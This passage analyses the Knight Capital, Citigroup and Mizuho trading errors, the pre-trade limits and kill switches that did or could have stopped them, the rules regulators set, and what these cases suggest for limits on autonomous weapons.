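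People knew something was wrong for most of the 45 minutes, which is more than twice as long as Apollo 13's crew and ground control needed to find the source of their trouble. That was enough time to disconnect a router, though perhaps not to understand the problem. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues instead that the computers were so fast that there was little time to stop them. Their speed did make the delay expensive, adding an average of about $148 million to Knight's positions and $10 million to its eventual loss each minute.

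### The repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedures for such an emergency. It relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. The SEC found that, in one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored Power Peg on those servers. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began to do what the eighth had been doing.

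Restoring the old software was reasonable, because engineers commonly go back to the last working version when trouble starts just after an update. But the old version had worked in July because orders did not yet carry the flag, and the team was now sending it orders that did.

According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account that draws partly on people who worked there, staff first suspected the firm's new and experimental trading algorithms and switched them off. They later used logs to trace the problem to the router. The account also gives a different explanation for the missed server: the script that installed the code failed to connect to one machine, skipped it and reported success. If so, a second technician would have helped only by checking the server itself and not the script's report. The details are uncertain, because the account gives the router ten servers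 instead of eight and puts Knight's positions $1 billion higher than the SEC does.

It is also unclear what stopped the orders. According to the second-hand account, Knight threw a kill switch at 10:15, but according to the report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange shut the firm off. The SEC does not explain how the orders stopped. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared the exchange's trading volume that morning with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, then fell sharply and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

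A single shutdown at 10:15 doesn't fit that decline well, so part of the flow had probably stopped earlier. We would expect the late peak if the attempted repair had spread the fault to more servers, but the SEC doesn't give a time for the repair.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. This is narrower than the explanation in press coverage, which blamed the lack of an off switch. Even a firm with an off switch can lose 45 minutes if its staff don't know when to use it.

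### A $2 million limit connected to nothing

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, counting shares owned and shares sold short together. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. We can estimate how soon a connected limit would have acted by dividing the final positions by the 2,700 seconds in 45 minutes:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

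At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. This calculation assumes that the positions grew steadily, but the volume figures show that trading started more slowly and sped up. Even if the positions had grown at only a twentieth of the average rate during the first minute, the account would have reached the limit in about 16 seconds, several minutes before the exchange's call.

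At a loss of 7 cents on the dollar, a $2 million position would have cost Knight about $140,000. Even a limit 100 times looser would have greatly reduced the loss. At the average rate, Knight would have reached $200 million in 81 seconds and lost about $14 million. The real positions and losses would have been somewhat larger, because orders already on their way to the market could still have produced trades. A limit based on PMON's figures would also have triggered late, because PMON was running behind.

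However, $2 million was a tight limit for a firm of Knight's size, and the 33 Account held positions from several sources. If ordinary business sometimes took the account over that level, a hard block would have stopped customers' orders for no good reason. That risk would justify choosing the number carefully, and raising it if necessary, but it is a poor reason to leave the limit unconnected. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

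### How much of this is hindsight?

John Allspaw, an engineer who ran infrastructure and operations at the online marketplace Etsy, objects to treating the SEC order as an explanation of the accident. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), he argues that the order only compares what Knight did with what the rules required, and does not explain why the firm's staff thought their actions made sense. Unlike aviation, electronic trading had no body separate from the regulator to investigate accidents.

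Allspaw also thinks the SEC judged Knight's controls by their outcome. The same controls were in place the day before, and nobody was calling them inadequate then. Almost any system failure has warning signs that people missed, and an engineer may receive so many automatic messages that 97 more would hardly stand out. Allspaw wants to know whether staff had seen such e-mails before, whether they trusted them, and what had convinced the technician that all eight servers were up to date.

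His objection is persuasive about the e-mails and the attempted repair but weaker on the missing limit. As one reader pointed out in a reply to the article, the SEC had called for automatic limits of this kind in 2010. Knight had also had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

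*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) compares Perrow's theory of normal accidents with research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to that research, well-run organisations can prevent disasters by noticing and learning from small failures. The Knight case partly supports each view. The leftover code, the reused flag, the missed server and the moved counter did little harm separately, and nobody foresaw the combination. The repair also made things worse, as Perrow had warned safety measures can.

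The high-reliability view explains more of the loss, though. Nobody had to foresee that particular combination to prevent most of the damage, because a check on the number of shares leaving the router would have caught any fault that made it trade too much.

### Stopping before anyone knows why

Senior people at Knight watched the positions grow, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that they lacked the authority to disconnect the router. They lacked a diagnosis, a rehearsed procedure and an automatic limit. The diagnosis was the hardest of these to get quickly and the least necessary, because they needed to understand the fault only to find the faulty server. They could have disconnected the whole router knowing only that it was trading far too much.

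Knight had reasons to hesitate. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) points out that market makers like Knight have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, whereas other high-frequency firms can switch off at the first sign of trouble. This was a major error, but somebody had to be willing to call it one. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, later said he was wary of market-operated kill switches because they might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part was faulty. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* found this odd, since such a switch might have saved him a lot of money. A switch for the router alone would have met his objection and interrupted only around a tenth of Knight's trading.

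People who do stop early may get little thanks. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its systems and halted trading for about three hours. Allspaw (2019) calls this a "sacrifice decision", in which an organisation accepts a sure loss now to avoid a possibly worse one. He and three colleagues sent the New York Times a piece praising the exchange. The newspaper rejected it and ran one that called the exchange bumbling and the halt unnecessary.

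Scharre's *Army of None* retells Knight's story as a possible analogue for autonomous weapons, according to a review by AI and Faith. The comparison works best for the type of fault involved. If an army updates the software on only seven of its eight launchers, the eighth could interpret the same message from headquarters differently, and going back to the old version might make all eight misread it. A check on output would help there too. If a commander has assigned three targets and the launchers have fired forty missiles, the check should stop them before anyone knows the cause.

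Stopping is much riskier for an air-defence crew under attack than it was for Knight, which would have lost some business that morning. The crew may also be less likely to notice a fault, as in 2003, when Patriot missile crews trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. A limit on launches would have to be high enough for a real mass attack, and a crew that reached the limit would need a quick way to approve more launches.

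## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: a mistaken human instruction carried out by machine

At 8:56 a.m. on 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares sent an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked more than half of the order, and an execution algorithm started selling the rest. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later. Unlike Knight's router, which had traded far more than anyone ordered, Citigroup's algorithm followed its instructions, but the order was more than 7,000 times larger than the trader intended.

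The fullest accounts are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Final Notice* (2024), in which the two UK regulators explained why they were fining the firm. The FCA supervises how firms behave in markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of the largest firms.

### A number in the wrong field

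The decision behind the order was sound. A client wanted to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup with a position of just over $1 billion that would lose money if share prices fell. To offset part of that risk, the trader planned to sell some of the shares in the index, starting with $58 million of European shares.

A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket of shares was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order straight into the desk's order system. The system had two fields for size, one for dollar value and one for number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. The system then built a basket for 58 million units, each worth about $7,700, made up of 349 orders in 13 countries.

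The trader then checked the basket's value, but looked at only one field. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's previous closing price. The data feed for the price was down, so the system used a default of minus one and the field showed minus 58 million, which was the expected figure apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. Leaving the field blank would have been safer, because the trader might then have checked one of the others.

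### 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

A pop-up then appeared with 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through another 39 screens. The PRA counted 65 warnings from hard blocks, and the rest came from soft blocks. The trader could have cancelled the whole basket with one button, but clicked another that overrode every soft warning at once, with no need to scroll.

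Most of the soft warnings concerned single orders worth more than $50 million or larger than 30 percent of an average day's trading in the share. The most important warning, at the bottom of the list, came from Citigroup's soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million. But without an index price the system could not display the basket's total value, so the warning mentioned only a lack of market data. The missing data had also weakened the trader's own check, which this warning should have backed up.

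A second pop-up asked for final confirmation and showed the number of orders still in the basket, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK. Poor design explains much of what happened with the first pop-up, but the second clearly showed the correct value.

Neither regulator explains why the trader clicked, though an earlier incident on the same desk suggests it was habit. In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up about price limits on a $12.5 million basket. The warning was accurate, because a software update had mistakenly applied limits meant for clients' orders to the bank's own trades. The trader noticed the problem only when the orders were filling unusually slowly, and said that traders often saw this pop-up because of problems with data and price limits. Internal reviews that year had also found that managers in the share-trading business did not monitor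 how traders overrode soft blocks.

Clicking through warnings is a reasonable habit when nearly all of them are harmless. If a trader sees 20 warnings a day and one in 10,000 is serious, a serious one will appear about every two years. Experience may strengthen the habit. The PRA described the person who made the 2022 error as an "experienced trader", according to Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures*.

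### What the automatic limits stopped

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
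| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The seven rejections were due more to luck, since they resulted from missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The remaining orders went to a volume-weighted average price algorithm, which would have spread the selling over the rest of the day.

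Once selling began, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders. Most suspensions came from a control on how fast the system was sending messages. Another control suspended an order if the share's price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived, but it suspended only eight. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error.

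The algorithm's slow pace also helped. If it had sold $189 billion evenly until the main European exchanges closed, it would have sold about $5.8 billion in the first 14 minutes, roughly four times what it did sell. The suspensions explain part of the difference, and a shortage of buyers probably explains some of it too, because every order in the basket exceeded 95 percent of the average daily trading in its share.

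Automatic controls had stopped or suspended 94 percent of the mistaken basket by value before the trader cancelled it. Either of two further limits would have stopped all of it. The first was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had never had one. The second was a hard block on orders above 95 percent of average daily volume, which Citigroup applied to orders going directly to exchanges but not to those passing through its algorithms. Within two weeks of the error, the London desk had both limits, and Citigroup had lowered the ceiling on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

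But a $4 billion limit stops only enormous mistakes. If the trader had typed one zero too many and ordered $580 million of sales, the new block would have let the basket through, and soft warnings would have been the main defence. People still have to catch smaller errors like that, because Citigroup couldn't set the limit much lower without sometimes stopping genuine business; this one client's trade was worth over $1 billion.

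### Who noticed, and when

Within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, a monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts showed that all these orders came from the same trader. But the team that normally watched the screen was on planned leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. Eight minutes before the error, the team had handed the job to a desk that usually monitored outside clients' orders.

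That desk did not pass on the alerts. Its staff answered clients' questions about the falling prices, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the team should have received. The team e-mailed the first desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

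At 9:07 the trader opened the firm's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected to see a position of $1.075 billion that would gain if shares rose, but saw one of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, and it was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

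The trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to find the cause and stop the selling. At Knight, staff noticed within minutes but took most of an hour to stop the orders. Citigroup's trader knew what the position should have been, had entered the order personally, and could cancel it. The cancellation mattered because no limit held back the last 42 orders and the monitoring desk could release the suspended ones.

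An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The drop lasted only a few minutes. The FCA says only that the selling "coincided" with the drop. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4 cents for each dollar of shares sold.

The fines cost more than the error did. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling early. BaFin (2024), the German regulator, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt firm another €13 million.

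### An earlier mistaken order

On 8 December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company listed that day, for ¥610,000, but instead offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. Only 14,500 shares existed. *The Legal Responsibilities of the Stock Exchange to Participants* (Senzu, 2013) gives the timings that the Tokyo District Court established. A warning appeared that the price was beyond the limit, and the trader pressed Enter twice to dismiss it. Mizuho noticed the mistake and sent a cancellation after 85 seconds, but it failed because of a defect in the exchange's software. Exchange staff soon suspected a mistake and telephoned Mizuho's registered contact, but a different employee answered. The exchange had still not halted trading several minutes later, when Mizuho began buying up its own order to clear it.

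Mizuho lost ¥40 billion, according to The Japan Times' *FSA gives Mizuho Securities improvement order for error* (2005). The court held the exchange 70 percent at fault for the damage after 9:35, when it could have halted trading. Senzu thinks this was too generous to Mizuho, and compares the firm to a householder who starts a fire through gross carelessness and then complains about the firefighters.

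Mizuho's trader ignored a warning, as Citigroup's did. Mizuho caught its mistake much sooner, but this helped little because the cancellation didn't work. In *Improvement Measures to Prevent the Placement of Erroneous Orders* (2006), Mizuho Financial Group promised louder and larger alarms and a limit on order size tied to the number of shares in existence. It also began requiring a second person to check a warning before anyone switched it off.

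### Is the person above the machine the safeguard?

Citigroup attributed the episode to "an individual error", in a statement quoted in Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. The PRA agreed that a person's mistake was the immediate cause but held that the firm's controls should have caught it. The case counts against treating human approval as the main protection, because the trader approved the order at three successive screens.

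The check that worked was in the risk system, where the trader compared the result with a figure that came from the client's trade and didn't depend on what they had typed. In the other three, they were reviewing on screen an instruction they had just written and believed to be right. As in the flash crash, comparing the algorithm's sales with the parent order would have revealed no error. Software could check an order against its purpose if someone recorded that purpose separately. A sale of $444 billion to offset a position of about $1 billion would fail that test.

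People also have to maintain automatic limits, as the PRA's record of Citigroup's other failures shows. In January 2021 the firm switched off a check in its order router that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug disabled several others at the same time. Nobody noticed for four months. Then the router sent over a million child orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, until the exchange noticed and Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order. The firm's monitors had received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that should have sent one. In another part of the business, traders changed a limit on quote size about 985 times without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Still, people can set and test limits on a quiet day, whereas the trader had to judge 711 warnings in the middle of a trade.

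A commander's staff could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an officer wants a group of drones to attack up to 20 vehicles within 2 kilometres of a bridge but types 20 into the radius field. The drones would then search an area 100 times as large, and every attack would match the order as entered. The error here would start with the officer, whereas the Patriot crews trusted a machine's mistaken identification.

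A hard limit on the search area would catch this error, but it would probably miss a radius of 3 kilometres entered instead of 2. A second officer could catch the smaller error by checking the area on a map against the original request, without relying on the first officer's screen. That check would take a minute or two, which staff have time for when planning a strike but may not when missiles are already on their way.

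## Kill switches and order limits in law and in daily practice

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how, when brokers handled orders on paper, someone at each step looked at the order, knew where the market was trading, and could judge whether it contained a clerical error. Programs now do most of this checking. An order can be checked against several automatic limits between the firm and the exchange, and people mainly get involved afterwards, when an alert appears or somebody has to decide whether to use a kill switch. A program can block an order in a fraction of a second, but one unusually careful firm took almost half an hour to decide to use its kill switch.

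### From a single order to the whole firm

The Chicago Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and suppliers around 2011. As part of this work, Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, reported on nine firms that traded with their own money.

The simplest controls check each order separately. A price collar blocks an order priced too far from the market, and a size limit blocks one for too many shares or too much money. All nine firms had a maximum order size, but only about half checked prices. These checks run automatically before the order leaves the firm. They catch typing errors well but, as at Knight, can miss a program that keeps repeating a reasonable order. EU law partly covers this gap by requiring price collars to work over a set period as well as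 order by order, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*.

Limits on message rate are a more direct way to catch repetition. Most of the nine firms capped the number of orders they could send per millisecond, second or minute, partly to respect the exchanges' capacity rules and partly to detect a program that had gone wrong. EU law also requires a "repeated automated execution throttle", which counts how many times a strategy has run and automatically disables the system at a set number. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff decides to switch it back on.

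Position, credit and loss limits apply to the combined effect of a firm's orders. If a firm may hold 200,000 shares of a company and already has 196,000, a position limit blocks an ordinary order for 5,000 more. All nine firms had position limits that applied during the day, and all but one halted trading based on some measure of profit and loss. When a limit was reached, some systems stopped trading or sold off what the firm held, while others only sent the trader a message. One firm gave higher limits to the traders who made the most money, although past profits are a poor guide to how much damage a faulty program could do.

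The firms' risk systems calculated these totals within microseconds to seconds, but the totals were only as current as the data used. Exchanges send firms and brokers a record of completed trades, called a drop copy. Some exchanges sent it almost immediately and others hours later or at the end of the day, so a limit that relied on a slow exchange's drop copy would take effect late.

People take over during live monitoring. EU rules require monitoring software to raise an alert within five seconds of the event, and the text on EUR-Lex sets the same limit for exchanges' own alerts. People may still respond slowly. Citigroup's alerts appeared within seconds, but the desk on duty did not pass them on.

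All nine firms also had a kill button. Depending on the firm, it could stop one trader, one strategy, one product, trading on one exchange, or everything. Traders, risk managers or the chief operating officer could press it. Most buttons were manual, though some firms may have programmed theirs to act in certain circumstances. All nine had also signed up for "cancel on disconnect" wherever an exchange offered it, so that the exchange would automatically cancel a firm's open orders if the link between them failed. Exchanges differed in which orders they cancelled, so a firm that lost its link could be unsure which of its orders were still open.

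A trading firm's clearing broker is financially responsible for the firm's trades. Some brokers routed customers' orders through a server that applied the brokers' own limits, some set limits on the exchange's server, and others relied on the exchange's checks alone. A firm that uses several brokers can build up a position that none of them sees in full.

The exchange can act when the firm and broker have not. The EU rule for exchanges, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires an exchange to be able to limit each member's orders per second, suspend a member's access, and cancel its unexecuted orders. The exchange can suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing broker or the regulator. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a runaway program that had a large effect on prices, but not one that built up a position slowly.

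| Control | What triggers it | Who or what acts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size checks | One order outside the set range | Program | Before the order leaves the firm |
| Message and repetition limits | Too many orders or too many runs of a strategy | Program; in the EU a person restarts a disabled strategy | As soon as the count reaches the limit |
| Position, credit and loss limits | A total that is too high | Program, or a person after an alert | Microseconds to seconds with current data |
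| Live monitoring | Unusual trading | Person | Alert within five seconds in the EU; no fixed time for the response |
| Firm's kill switch | Heavy losses, a fault, or loss of oversight | Usually a person | Fast once pressed; the decision may take minutes |
| Broker's limits and cut-off | A customer exceeding its limits | Program for limits, person for most cut-offs | Depends on the broker's data |
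| Exchange's suspension and cancellation | A request, a lost connection, or the exchange's own concern | Program for a lost connection, otherwise usually a person | Immediate for a lost connection; several phone calls in Knight's case |

The controls that depend on people come into play after a fault has passed the faster, automated ones. The people operating them must deal with problems that the programs did not detect, often with less time than the designers of the limits had.

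### Who must have which control

The main U.S. rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, after reports that some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges without adequate limits. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). These thresholds apply to each customer's total and to the broker's own total.

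The SEC's adopting release extends the duty to orders that appear erroneous. Surveillance staff must also receive trade reports immediately. The broker must keep "direct and exclusive" control of the safeguards, so a customer can't set the limits meant to protect the broker from that customer.

Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The SEC estimates that the rule covers about 500 brokers and takes each about 160 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. The rule sets no figures for the thresholds and does not mention a kill switch. Certification makes the chief executive answerable for the limits, but it can't show that they are low enough to stop a runaway program in time.

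EU law places duties on the trading firm itself and does require a kill switch. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) says a firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm can therefore cancel only some of its orders, which partly answers the objection Knight's chief executive raised to switches that stop a whole firm.

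Article 15 covers the automatic limits and Article 16 covers live monitoring, including the five-second alert. After an alert, the firm must act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also test its contact procedures periodically, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours. Such contact failed at Citigroup, where one monitoring team e-mailed another about the mistaken order and got no reply.

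The rules leave firms considerable freedom in how they set and use these limits. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, tried to narrow that freedom with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, but it explains what national regulators should expect. It draws on an EU-wide check of firms in 2024. That check followed the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which happened on the day of Citigroup's mistaken order.

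ESMA says a trader must not be able to get past a hard block with a colleague's consent or by splitting the order into smaller pieces, and changing the limit requires a review that involves risk management and compliance. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that overriding them take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entering them would have slowed the Citigroup trader but might not have exposed the mistake, since someone who believes a number is correct can easily type it into the same wrong field twice.

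A review of that kind would suit a limit on the area a drone may search, but it helps little with a cap on launches, because an air-defence crew might need to exceed the cap within seconds.

Another part of the briefing applies better to military command. ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if a program determined its timing, price or quantity, so firms that have a trader authorise each order before it goes out are still subject to the rules on algorithmic trading. A similar test for weapons would depend on which parts of an attack the software had decided, and a person's approval at the end would not exempt the weapon from limits and testing.

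In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, proposed a detailed set of rules called Regulation AT. It would have required firms that trade by algorithm to have pre-trade limits and a means of cancelling their orders. Firms objected especially to a provision that would have let the government inspect their source code without a subpoena. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading, put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. This approach lets exchanges adapt as technology changes, but it puts more of the burden on them, and they usually know less than the firm about what a program is supposed to do.

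### What firms actually had

Before these rules were well established, runaway algorithms were common. Six of the nine trading firms told Clark and Ranjan that they had lost control of one or been affected by another firm's. In the wider set of interviews, two of four clearing brokers and every exchange reported the same, and the incidents across all these groups had no common cause.

One incident closely resembled Knight's failure. A program was sending sell orders but not recording the exchange's confirmations, so it kept sending more. The firm's risk system detected the problem within seconds and shut down trading. The firm then changed the program to count the orders it sent each second. Knight's router also did not register when it had finished, but Knight had no working limit to stop the orders. How much damage this fault does depends almost entirely on what happens to the orders after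 they leave the program.

Repairs caused trouble here too. After one runaway program, a firm added checks on order size and credit. A second program then went out of control because somebody had introduced a bug while fixing the first. A few firms put new strategies into use within minutes by altering old code, which left little time to find such bugs.

The firms had the technology for stricter checks, but none applied every check to every strategy, and most left some out to save time. The Chicago Fed found that brokers were also under pressure to save time, and some advertised how quickly they could check a customer's order. Each had a reason to hope that someone later in the process would catch a mistake. An exchange can remove the temptation to skip checks by checking every order itself, because the delay is then the same for all its members. Armed forces have no equivalent body to slow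 both sides equally, so a commander who adds a check has to accept that the enemy may go without one and act faster.

More recent reviews found fewer missing controls but more confusion about who was responsible for them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms of different sizes. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them the firm's own gateway blocked any order that breached a limit. But some had not clearly assigned responsibility for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms knew little about how those algorithms were developed.

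The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These sources are good evidence that the limits existed, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a crisis. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator went beyond private feedback in two cases and required attestations, which are formal statements by a firm that it has met or will meet a requirement. ESMA's 2024 check had a similar result across the EU. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust.

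In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes the failings its examiners find. The 2026 edition lists brokers that set unreasonable limits, changed them during the day without proper approval, or had no way to ensure that a temporary increase ended. Citigroup had made this last mistake with the price threshold it raised during the pandemic. In the 2025 edition, FINRA criticised brokers for leaving certain types of order out of their price checks, as Knight had done with orders for the opening auction.

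None of these reviews used a random sample, and FINRA lists failings without saying how common they are. Still, the reviews suggest that installing a limit is easier than managing it. Someone has to choose the number, notice when the business or markets have changed, and remember to undo exceptions, and this work continues for years after installation.

### What it costs to stop

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders but doesn't sell what the firm already owns. Suppose a market maker has just bought 10,000 shares at $40 and has an open order to sell them. Pressing the switch cancels the sell order and leaves the firm with $400,000 of shares. If the price falls 1 percent before it can trade again, it loses $4,000. A firm that trades hundreds of different stocks and futures at once may have many half-finished trades like this. Some of Clark and Ranjan's nine firms bought a separate trading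 platform as a backup, partly so that staff could sell positions by hand.

People who suspect a fault have to weigh this cost against the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss per minute if it is, T the minutes needed to find out, and C the cost of stopping when nothing is wrong. Stopping at once is cheaper on average if

p × L × T > (1 − p) × C

Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran. If its staff had needed five minutes to investigate and a false alarm would have cost $1 million, they should have stopped the router as soon as they thought there was a 2 percent chance of a real fault. If a faulty program would instead lose $10,000 a minute and an unnecessary stop would cost $100,000, a firm that needed the same five minutes should stop first only if the chance of a real fault is above two-thirds.

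Firms can estimate L and C in advance, which would give staff a rule they could follow without a debate. They can also reduce C by installing switches that halt one strategy instead of the whole firm, so that people can reasonably press them on weaker evidence. For an air-defence crew, C may include a missile hitting a city. The calculation can then favour leaving the system on even when a fault is fairly likely, which is a good reason to make it possible to stop one launcher without stopping them all.

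People who see a fault may also hesitate because they are unsure whether they have the authority to stop the program. One of the nine firms addressed this by letting various other employees, including risk staff, switch programs off, although only traders could switch them on. Another firm made the head of each trading desk sign a contract accepting personal liability for breaches of risk limits. It once charged a desk head for an entire loss, and desk heads got no share of any profit made by breaking a limit. Such terms give people a strong reason to respect limits, but less reason to stop a faulty program that has not yet breached one.

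An incident at Tyler Capital shows how long the decision can take even when everyone knows who must make it. Tyler is a London trading firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. The firm gave Min and Borch access to staff, internal documents and incident reports. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both high-speed cables that Tyler used to monitor its system in the United States, although the firm's network provider had laid them far apart so that one accident wouldn't cut both.

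Tyler's program was running on a server next to the exchange's computers near Chicago, so it could go on trading normally, but the staff in London had lost their fast view of what it was doing. After an automatic alert, the head of trading followed a prepared procedure. He switched to the exchange's slower monitoring tool, spoke to the network company, and assessed the risk. He decided the slower tool wasn't good enough and used the kill switch. The whole process took almost 30 minutes. The cables were back in service about 12 hours later, and staff then checked every order and kept a backup network running for another 12 hours.

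Thirty minutes would have been far too long if the program had been losing money, and Min and Borch think that most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure. But Tyler stopped a program that was working. It treated the lack of supervision as reason enough, even though the program was not losing money and the firm lost business every hour it was out of the market.

Armed forces could apply the same principle and order an automated weapon to stop attacking when it loses contact with its supervisors. But an enemy who learned this would have a strong reason to jam the weapon's radio, whereas nobody dragged the anchor across Tyler's cables to stop it trading. If commanders instead let the weapon continue without contact, supervisors could not use the kill switch when they know least. Limits built into the weapon on how long it can operate, how far it can go and how many targets it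 can attack would still work, because they need no signal from outside.

Firms that stop trading also harm the market, as happened in the flash crash, when many withdrew at once. Min and Borch suggest more strongly obliging market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods. At the time of their study, the London Stock Exchange required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility. Min and Borch accept that a stronger duty would have to allow a firm to use its kill switch when necessary. Regulators would then have to decide which stops were justified, and a firm that expected to be questioned afterwards might wait longer before stopping.

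### How often firms test and use the switch

In the EU, firms must assess their compliance every year, and ESMA expects them to cover each article of the regulation, including the one on kill switches. ESMA also says that a firm should consider retesting after changing the switch's logic. Firms must stress test their systems to show that they can handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades in the past six months. Such a test might reveal a weakness like that of Knight's monitoring screen, which fell behind under heavy trading.

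A capacity test checks the equipment, but not whether people would decide in time. Tyler came closer to testing that in 2018, when it hired a US law firm to run a simulated disaster followed by mock questioning from regulators. In the scenario, the system's strategies interacted badly and built up large positions while the usual monitoring was out of order. Staff had to relax some of Tyler's controls to make the disaster possible. The law firm judged the protections extremely strong, but Tyler still formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures. Min and Borch consider Tyler more committed to such precautions than most firms, so its exercise is not evidence of normal practice.

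The main studies of trading firms don't report how often people press the kill switch. Min and Borch, who drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions, describe its use as routine when losses become excessive, but give no count. Clark and Ranjan describe who may press it and what it stops, but not how often anyone had used or tested it. The FCA's published findings of 2025 don't mention kill switches.

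These studies show that firms commonly have kill switches, but not how often staff use them too late or unnecessarily. Tyler's half hour is a single case, and nobody was losing money at the time. An army considering a similar control would learn more from records of its own exercises, especially the time between the first alert and the decision to stop, and the number of stops that proved unnecessary.

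## Trading pauses, and the proposal to copy them in war

A kill switch stops one firm's trading, so it can't do much when many firms' programs each work as designed and together drive prices down, as they did in 2010. Exchanges deal with that danger by pausing trading for everyone. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want a treaty that would pause automated weapons on every side of a conflict. In markets, pauses have been good at preventing absurd prices but less reliable at stopping large falls. They also depend on an authority that can impose them on all traders at once, and armies have no such authority above them.

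### How US markets pause

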